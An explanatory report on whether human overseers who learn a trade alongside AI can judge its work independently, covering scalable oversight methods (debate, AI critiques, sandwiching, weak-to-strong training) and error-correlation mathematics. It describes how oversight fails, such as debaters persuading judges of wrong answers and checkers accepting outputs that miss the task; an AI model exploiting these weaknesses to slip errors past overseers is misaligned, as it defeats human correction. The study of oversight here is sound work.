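# Can human overseers build independent expertise when trained alongside the AI they supervise?

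## How people supervise AI and how people become expert

Human overseers of AI judge what a system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Until recently, nearly all overseers had learned their trade before AI could do much of it. People entering a trade now often learn it while using an AI system, and some will later have to approve the work of the same kind of system.

*When AI builds itself* describes how employees' work changes with experience at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. New employees commonly start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal instead, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Claude can now do the first kind of task and much of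 the second. A new programmer might therefore give the export button to Claude, see that the repair works, and do the same with the next few hundred tasks. Five years later, that programmer might be senior and responsible for approving changes that Claude proposes to a payment system. The programmer's record would look excellent, but nobody would know how much of that work they could have done alone, or whether they would notice a kind of fault that Claude regularly overlooks.

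### Where human judgment enters

Human judgment first shapes an AI system during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, human raters compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like those the raters preferred. If raters regularly prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones, the model may learn to give fluent wrong answers, even to questions that no rater saw.

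People also evaluate the finished model before its release. They write tests, grade answers, read records of what the model did, and decide whether it is fit for use. AI systems already share this work. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude takes part in automated evaluations and safety audits, and in writing and reviewing code.

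Once a system is in use, the overseer watches it and steps in where necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The tool marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the image and decides what to do, a senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the tool's behaviour. Overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, often means approving an action before the agent takes it.

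Lawmakers also rely on such people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards. But appointing an overseer doesn't ensure that errors are caught. According to Gaube and colleagues, that depends on whether anyone could detect the error, whether this overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. Better displays can make errors easier to detect, and more authority can make interventions more effective, but the overseer's own ability usually comes from years of doing the work.

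### Supervising systems that are better than the supervisor

The radiologist in this example can at least read the scan. Supervision is harder when the AI is better at the task than the person judging it. Methods meant to let people supervise AI in that situation are called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as reliable supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or is trying to mislead them. Most proposals let the person use help from AI, often from the model being supervised.

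In debate, a model proposes an answer to a question and then argues both for and against it, while a human judge decides which side to believe. The full method trains each side to win. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise the better argument, though training also rewards the side defending a wrong answer for making it persuasive.

With AI-written critiques, a model lists considerations that bear on the quality of an output, possibly its own, and a person takes these into account when rating the output. People then supervise the critic in the same way, so in principle a chain of assistants can extend human judgment to tasks that no person could check directly.

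Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts only score the results at the end. For example, an experiment could test whether people with no medical training can get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good and bad research. In a simplified first test, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone.

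In both debate and critique-assisted rating, a person still has to weigh the models' arguments or critiques and decide. That takes general good sense as well as knowledge of the subject, and people acquire that knowledge slowly.

### Performing well and having learned

People become good at judging code or scans largely by making many attempts and finding out which ones failed. The attempts give them something to correct, and without feedback they can repeat the same mistake for years. An AI assistant changes both, since it can supply the answer before the learner tries and can also tell the learner whether the answer was right.

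Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance, though the two look alike during training. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge observable during or immediately after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that let a person retain a skill and transfer it to new situations. One can change without the other, and some conditions of practice improve one while impairing the other.

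Physical guidance is the example closest to this report's subject. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people practised following a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon after it. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group retained no more of the skill than people who had only watched. Later experiments with levers and arm movements similarly found that guidance improved performance while it lasted but worsened it afterwards.

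Harder practice can lower performance during training but improve it later. In one study, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid, practising either one shape at a time or all four in mixed order. The mixed-order group solved fewer problems during practice but more a week later. In another study, people learned to find faults in a simulated chemical plant, a task similar to what many overseers do. Those who practised on a wide variety of faults made more errors in training but afterwards solved more problems of a kind they had not met before.

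There is also evidence that trying to recall or guess an answer helps people learn it. Readers who tried to recall a passage remembered less of it five minutes later than readers who reread it, but more after two days and after a week, even though nobody had told them what they had got wrong. In other experiments, people had to guess which word went with "whale" before seeing the answer, "mammal". They almost always guessed wrong, but they still learned the pair better than people who had read it without guessing.

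Learners rarely notice any of this. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students judged cramming more effective than spacing out their study, though a very large body of evidence contradicts them. A trainee who finishes work quickly and correctly with AI help is therefore likely to feel well trained, and a manager who looks only at the finished work has little reason to disagree.

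It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional work with AI. Most of the experiments concern movements, word lists or short texts, over periods of minutes to weeks, and a chatbot's explanation differs from physical guidance on a joystick. The experiments do establish that work a person completes with help is evidence of how well they perform with help. Finding out what the person has learned requires measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well they do on new cases with no AI available, preferably after some time has passed.

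### Three ways for skill to go wrong

The most widely used terms for the damage AI might do to skill come from medicine. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. The terms are slightly older than the review, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing them together.

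Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The article suggests that the lawyer may eventually lose the feel for a strategic omission, a clause that should be there but is missing.

Never-skilling means never forming a skill because AI did the work during training. The programmer with the export button faces this risk. Doctors have also voiced this concern. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), reports differing opinions about the future. One participant spoke of worries about juniors "born into that system" who would lack certain skills. Others thought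 the software could help teach juniors, for example by highlighting the part of the trace that matters.

Experienced clinicians can be subject to never-skilling as well as deskilling. *AI In Dental Education* defines deskilling as a problem for experienced clinicians and never-skilling as a problem for beginners. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may have only a weak mental picture of a particular condition. That clinician is still a beginner with that condition, and AI can get in the way of learning about it.

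Mis-skilling differs in kind from the other two because the person does acquire a skill, but a faulty one. Abdulnour and colleagues define it as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through the AI's errors or bias. From here on, "inherited error" means a systematic AI mistake that a person keeps making after the AI is gone. An example is a radiologist who trained with a tool that misses small bleeds in one region of the brain and who now misses them without the tool.

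The last part of that definition matters because people also make mistakes while the AI is present, but for a different reason. They tend to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, which is called automation bias. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed erroneous answers from a language model. This is worrying for anyone who wants those students to supervise such a model, but it doesn't show inherited error, which would require the students to make the same mistakes later, without the model.

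### Why practice without AI is becoming scarce

This matters because AI already does a large share of the work at the companies that develop it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Montoro reported that the company's prospectus gave a figure of over 90% of code contributions for September. The prospectus does not define a contribution or specify how much of the code goes into use without human changes, so the figure should not be read as the share of all programming effort. Still, the trend is clearly upward. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review, and one employee the company quoted had not written any code for about five months.

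The shift goes beyond typing. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of its own product, and a hospital or a law firm will look different. But oversight of AI matters a great deal at Anthropic, and the ordinary work through which people used to become competent is disappearing fastest there.

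*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Anthropic also expects that once the AI's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code entirely and only review it. If both expectations are right, newer reviewers will oversee this work without ever having written code themselves.

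### Less skilled, or wrong in the same places

Discussions of AI and skill tend to conflate two reasons to worry about such reviewers. The first is that the overseer may be less skilled, through either deskilling or never-skilling. The World Economic Forum article discusses whether the human in charge could still do the job without the AI, and recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

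The other worry is that an overseer could pass every unassisted test and still miss the AI's errors. Suppose an AI misreads 10 scans in every 100, and two radiologists, each working without it, also misread 10. The first radiologist misreads only scans that the AI reads correctly, and so could catch all of the AI's errors. The second has the same score but misreads the same 10 scans as the AI, and would approve all 10 errors. Real cases will fall between these extremes, and error correlation measures where. It is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same cases than would be expected by chance.

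Independent competence here means skill that a person can use without AI and whose errors do not follow the AI's, so it addresses both worries. More practice without the system would probably help an overseer who is merely weak, but it would do little for the second radiologist if the same AI produced the answer key for the practice cases.

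## What oversight methods assume about the human judge

An overseer who misreads the same scans as the AI is a serious problem only if catching the AI's errors depends on the overseer's own skill. Some methods of oversight might work with any attentive person as judge, and then it would hardly matter how that person had learned the trade. The worry about overseers trained alongside AI therefore needs an argument, which has four premises:

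1. Every method of overseeing AI depends at some point on a human judgment.
2. That judgment improves the result only if it adds something the model lacks.
3. Adding it takes skill in the subject.
4. The person must have formed that skill without the model.

Few people dispute that oversight depends on human judgment at some point. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that even constitutional AI, in which a model's own feedback guides much of the training, starts with a phase of human feedback. Most of this judgment is still ordinary rating and review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight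 protocols in production. The proposed protocols would change what the human judge has to contribute, and they differ considerably in how much they rely on the judge's expertise.

### Debate and the capable judge

In debate, a person chooses between two models' arguments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Its example of counting primes shows how a weak judge might settle a hard question. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but Alice also has to state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent Bob picks it out. Alice then has to split that half, and after about 30 splits the two disagree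 about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues put this in general form by treating the judge as a quick procedure H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has an opening statement x that no reply y from Bob can defeat. Without an opponent, a quick judge can only handle questions whose answers come with a short, easily checked proof. With enough rounds of perfectly played debate, a quick judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe to be far larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. But the theorem picks a suitable H for each problem. It doesn't show that the person who happens to be judging is a suitable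 one.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether humans are good enough judges is "an empirical question". They imagine someone who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, judging a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow their dispute to an inference of roughly this form: A is the B of C, there is only one C, and it has only one B, so there is only one A. A person with basic mathematics could check that without knowing what the terms mean, though Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy. They also worry that judges will keep their existing beliefs, and suggest using majority votes, selecting better judges, or training them. They do not ask where the judges' knowledge came from, a question they had little reason to consider in 2018.

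Later theory has reduced the number of human judgments that a debate needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect very little of a transcript, even for complex tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that no other can beat on problems with stable subproblems, as long as the protocol takes human judgments as given. Reducing the number of judgments does not ensure their quality. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human errors in carrying out checks, but its guarantees then require an estimate of the error rate for each application.

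Debate can also fail when a debater defending a wrong answer builds long, complicated chains of argument that the honest debater cannot rebut simply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises experiments from 2020 that found this problem.

The two debaters are often copies of one model. If that model has learned something false, one copy is unlikely to object when the other relies on it, so the judge has to notice the error unaided. A judge who learned the same falsehood from that model will probably miss it.

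### Critics and the people who check them

A reviewer with an AI critic must decide which of the faults it lists are real and whether it missed any. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, and compared it with the contractors who helped train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs that contractors had planted, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors started from its list, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

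The contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to recognise false alarms. That takes knowledge of the subject. McAleese and colleagues say that some contractors clearly lacked this knowledge, for instance when the code used a particular Python library.

People contributed more to CriticGPT's training. Contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, and the researchers asked them to verify that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT thus learned from people who could think of bugs that the existing critic sometimes missed. Contractors who had learned to program with that critic would presumably find it harder to think of such bugs.

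*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an earlier system with a similar dependence. Its AI critiques helped labellers find more flaws in written answers, and the labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. But the model that wrote the critiques had learned from data that the same pool of labellers produced.

### What people added to the chatbot in sandwiching

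Sandwiching uses non-experts as judges in the hope of finding a technique reliable enough that they don't need expertise in the subject. The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues is dated because its chatbot was far weaker than current ones, but later work followed its approach.

Participants answered exam questions in specialised subjects, and questions about short stories that they had five minutes to consult. On the exam questions, people alone and the chatbot alone each got 57.2% right, though the best prompting raised the chatbot's score to 65.6%. People using the chatbot got 75.4%. On the stories, people alone got 48.6%, the chatbot at its best got 66.9%, and people using the chatbot got 76.8%.

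Each set of questions began with five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because they did too well alone, scoring 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues explain that including them would probably have violated a "key assumption" that participants lack knowledge or skill that the model can provide.

Since the remaining participants beat the chatbot, they must have added something. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations to find out what. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.52 messages, against 5.60 for those who ended up wrong, and participants did best when they sent none. If cross-examining the chatbot had produced the gains, we would expect participants who sent more messages to do better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants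 may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. The pattern did not appear for the stories, where participants had no prior knowledge.

This rule alone could produce almost exactly the score that assisted participants achieved. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores about 57%. If they instead take the chatbot's answer whenever they don't know, and the chatbot is right on 57% of those questions, they score about 76%. The match is partly luck, since people have hunches as well as knowledge, and questions that stump people may be harder for a chatbot too. Longer conversations may also be a sign of harder questions. Still, a person could reach this score without any skill at detecting the chatbot's errors. The rule stops working as models improve, because the person adds nothing once the chatbot also knows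 the answers they know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer alone. In the preliminary one, 192 people discussed two-option questions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, which was significantly worse. Those who also read a model-written argument for each option scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

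In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first recorded how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from the stronger GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, but not that its accuracy was 75%. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. One group also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group was more accurate than GPT-4.

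When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' confidence in its answer still rose after their research. Several explained that they had found nothing against the answer and concluded it was right. The research had some value, because participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But the judge-first procedure did little to protect people from the machine's influence when they had almost no knowledge to record at the start.

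Recchia and colleagues tested simple interventions on two-option questions, and on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts considered only 39% of its research suggestions useful. Given these limits, they write that their null results are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly, and that the bias may be weaker with better protocols or expert judges. If expertise weakens the bias, that supports the premise that useful oversight takes skill in the subject.

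People working without AI can add a good deal to an AI's judgments. Shi and colleagues had 416 online workers judge 3,957 safety-related items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Committees of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%. Lucky guesses must account for part of that 12.7%, but the workers were not specialists, so adding to an AI's judgments doesn't always take professional skill.

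Other committees saw Sonnet's top three answers, with reasons, before they judged. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as that of committees without help. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for committees without help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. Still, they show that overseers' overall accuracy can hold steady while they contribute less of the judgment that the AI lacks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, found that the type of help also matters.

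### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Weak-to-strong training assumes the least expertise in the human judge. A weak supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels in the hope that this student will outperform its supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested this with small models in the human role. They measured how much of the gap the student closed between its supervisor's score and the score it would reach if trained on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. It closed nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. Students closed particularly little of the gap when the task was to predict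 which chatbot answers people prefer.

According to Burns and colleagues, the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". If so, the human doesn't need to add knowledge. The human's errors still matter because the student model might learn to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that a human supervisor, errors included, may be easier to imitate than the small models were, because future models will probably represent human behaviour better than their student models represented the small models' behaviour.

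Supervisors also can't correct mistakes that they share with the student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. All the supervisors were models, so the results suggest only by analogy that a human supervisor should also differ from the model.

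### Debates in front of human judges

Debate experiments directly test whether people can judge well without knowing the subject. Early tests with one or two turns of debate found no significant benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a more successful version, in which judges could question the debaters about a story that the judges couldn't read. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

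Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Judges who were right at first stayed right only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

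Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. Debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no gain. When the researchers combined several people's answers, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. So people can benefit from a debate on a subject they know little about. But the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because about half of them held a false general belief about the topic, and some of the gain may come from undoing the effect of that belief.

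Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges. When the models judged without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Replacing human judges with AI models is therefore not yet a reliable way around human limits.

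Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because a model in normal use argues for the answer it has chosen, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method did better than judges who only heard a leading model argue for its own choice.

Following an argument takes skill, and judges can fail at it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, fuller of jargon, logically flawed or built around an early claim. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first,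 and 41% when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Knowing what counts as evidence may therefore help, although careful readers might simply be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to judge correctly.

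### Where a person can do without expertise

Some judgments require no expertise because they concern what the person wants. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the person prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. That preference adds something however capable the model becomes. Alice then objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. These are questions of fact, which the person could get wrong. Professional oversight often mixes preferences and facts, as when a patient decides how much risk a treatment is worth but somebody has to know how large the risk is.

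An overseer might also specialise in the AI instead of the subject. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers can train to detect AI failures without being experts in the task. For example, someone could learn that a tool is unreliable on blurred scans and send those to a radiologist. This works for known kinds of failure, but someone who can tell that the tool is wrong must first discover them. Dividing a task can also reduce how much each overseer needs to know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a way to combine weak human judgments on tasks that exceed any single expert's ability, though each contributor still needs some knowledge of their own part.

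Computer-checked proofs are the clearest exception. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI writes a proof that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reviewer doesn't have to follow the proof to know that it is valid, so one who learned mathematics from Claude is at no disadvantage.

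Someone still has to judge whether Lean checked the right statement. Fermat's theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version included a condition that no numbers could meet, it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a worthless proof. Many people could spot that error in such a short, famous statement, but it takes real knowledge to spot one with a new theorem about unfamiliar objects or a program that has to meet a long specification. Liu and colleagues mention the same weakness in automatic checkers used for training, which may accept outputs that don't do the intended task.

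### Where the judge's skill came from

The first three premises hold to different degrees for the four methods. How far people can check work they couldn't do themselves is a separate question.

| Method | What the person has to add | Skill in the subject | Skill formed without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A verdict that truth sways more than rhetoric does | Helpful; basic reasoning may sometimes be enough | Unstated; matters most where both debaters share an error |
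| Critiques | Rejection of false alarms, and faults the critic missed | Needed | Unstated |
| Sandwiching | Checks that expose the model's errors | Withheld from participants; experts or answer keys supply it for scoring | Presupposed of the experts |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels that point to the right task | Limited; the labels may contain errors | Unstated, though the kind of error matters |

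Gaube and colleagues come closest to stating the fourth premise. They warn that using AI systems may undermine the expertise people need to oversee them, and they call for deliberate investment in training. They are mainly concerned that lost practice and missing feedback would leave overseers less skilled. They do not discuss overseers who make the same mistakes as the AI.

The experiments don't test the premise either. They measure how people judge with various kinds of help, but none compares judges who learned a subject with the model to judges who learned it without the model. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a way to measure what people retain after checking claims with AI, partly through a delayed test, but its author has not yet validated the framework.

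The premise is also stronger than the argument requires. The argument requires only that the overseer not tend to make the same mistakes as the model, however the overseer learned. Someone who learned with a model's help could still make different mistakes from it, and someone who learned without any AI could share its mistakes because both relied on the same faulty textbook.

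## When an overseer's errors are independent of the AI's

People may call an overseer independent because they learned the skill without the AI, judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, or make errors that are statistically unrelated to the AI's. Each of these can be true without the others.

A radiologist who trained before AI tools existed owes none of her skill to the tool she now supervises. But if the tool's developers trained it on scans labelled by radiologists who learned from the same textbook as she did, she and the tool may miss the same small bleeds. She may also look at the tool's answer first and let it sway her.

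A younger colleague learned with the tool but always records her own reading before opening the tool's. This protects her from automation bias, but not from any mistakes the tool taught her, because she would make those before seeing its answer.

An overseer's errors can also be unrelated to the AI's when neither of the other conditions holds. An accountant who learned bookkeeping with an AI, and who always sees its figure for a company's inventory first, can still go to the warehouse and count the boxes. He will sometimes miscount, but his errors need not be related to the AI's.

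Two judges who never see each other's output can still make the same mistakes, so separation does not guarantee independent errors. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) assume in their basic model that human and AI judgments are statistically independent once the true answer is fixed. They describe this as an idealised setting in which neither judge sees the other's output.

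Organisational separation doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a widely used standard for checking software defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two firms could meet all three requirements while licensing the same AI model. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of judges, so the same overseer may be independent of one AI but make many of the same errors as another.

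Learning without the AI and judging before seeing its answer help an overseer catch the AI's errors to the extent that they keep the overseer's own errors independent of the AI's.

### How correlation changes the miss rate

An overseer and an AI whose errors are independent will still agree on most questions if both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they will agree on 82% of them, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. More disagreement would not make the overseer better. An overseer who disagreed with this AI on half the questions would have to be wrong on at least 40% of them, since the AI is wrong on only 10%.

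Let *a* be the AI's error rate, *b* the overseer's error rate and *r* the correlation between their errors. Then

chance that both err = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

The first term, *ab*, is how often both would err by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. Dividing their sum by *a* gives the miss rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer fails to catch.

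Suppose the AI errs on 10% of cases and the overseer on 20%. The square root is then 0.12. If *r* is 0, both err on 2% of cases, so the overseer misses 20% of the AI's errors. If *r* is 0.5, both err on 8% of cases, and the overseer misses 80%. The table applies this to 1,000 cases, of which the AI gets 100 wrong, and adds a weaker overseer whose errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| Overseer | Error rate | Correlation with the AI | AI errors missed, of 100 | Correct AI answers disputed, of 900 |
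|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Ben | 20% | 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| Clara | 30% | 0 | 30 | 270 |

Ben and Anna are equally accurate, but Ben misses four times as many of the AI's errors. Clara would do worse than Ben on any ordinary exam, yet she catches 70 of the AI's errors and he catches 20. An employer who chose overseers by exam scores alone would hire Ben over Clara.

The last column shows that Clara disputes more than twice as many correct answers as Ben, which makes more work because someone has to recheck each disputed case. Replacing the AI's answer with the overseer's would lower accuracy, because even Anna is right less often than the AI. People can use disagreements to choose which cases to check, but they still need a way to find out who is right.

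The calculation assumes that each case has only two possible answers, so an overseer who is wrong on the same case as the AI will reach the same answer and accept it. With more possible answers, the two could give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would still expose a problem.

The same value of *r* can also produce very different miss rates. With *r* at 0.1 and an overseer who errs on 20% of cases, the miss rate is 32% if the AI errs on 10% of cases, but about 60% if the AI errs on only 1%. When the AI makes few errors, a small extra overlap with the overseer's errors can cover most of them. An overseer who was good enough for an earlier system may therefore be inadequate for a better one, even with the same skill and the same correlation.

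### Hard cases

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two separately written programs in part of its wing controls, and Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg. The usual argument for the method was that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

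Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is unlikely even if the teams never meet. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programmers picked at random,

chance that both programs fail = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

If failures were unrelated, the probability of two programs failing together would be the square of the average failure probability. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs cause more programmers to make mistakes than others do, the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were unrelated, even if no programmer copied another's work.

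An overseer and an AI may find different cases hard, so the equation for them replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures how far cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Ghanem uses this form of the equation. Suppose half of all scans are blurred. The AI misreads 20% of the blurred scans, the overseer misreads 40% of them, and neither misreads any sharp ones. Their overall error rates are 10% and 20%, as in the earlier example. Even if their errors are unrelated among the blurred scans, both err on 4% of all scans, and the overseer misses 40% of the AI's errors instead of 20%. If the overseer instead misread 40% of the sharp scans and none of the blurred ones, the overseer would catch every error the AI made.

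Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation number could capture how errors coincide, since the overlap varies with the input. For example, an overseer's errors may be nearly independent of the AI's on sharp scans but not at all independent on blurred ones.

### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the engineers' assumption. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully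 checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

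Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch unusual faults more easily and leave the common ones behind. Exams and corrections might similarly remove a trainee's unusual mistakes first and leave the ones that the examiner also makes.

However, a shared misconception does not always lead to shared failures. The mistake about cosines caused programs to fail together on only eight of the million tests. To find out whether an overseer would miss an AI's errors, we need to know whether both go wrong on the same cases, not just whether they misunderstand the same thing.

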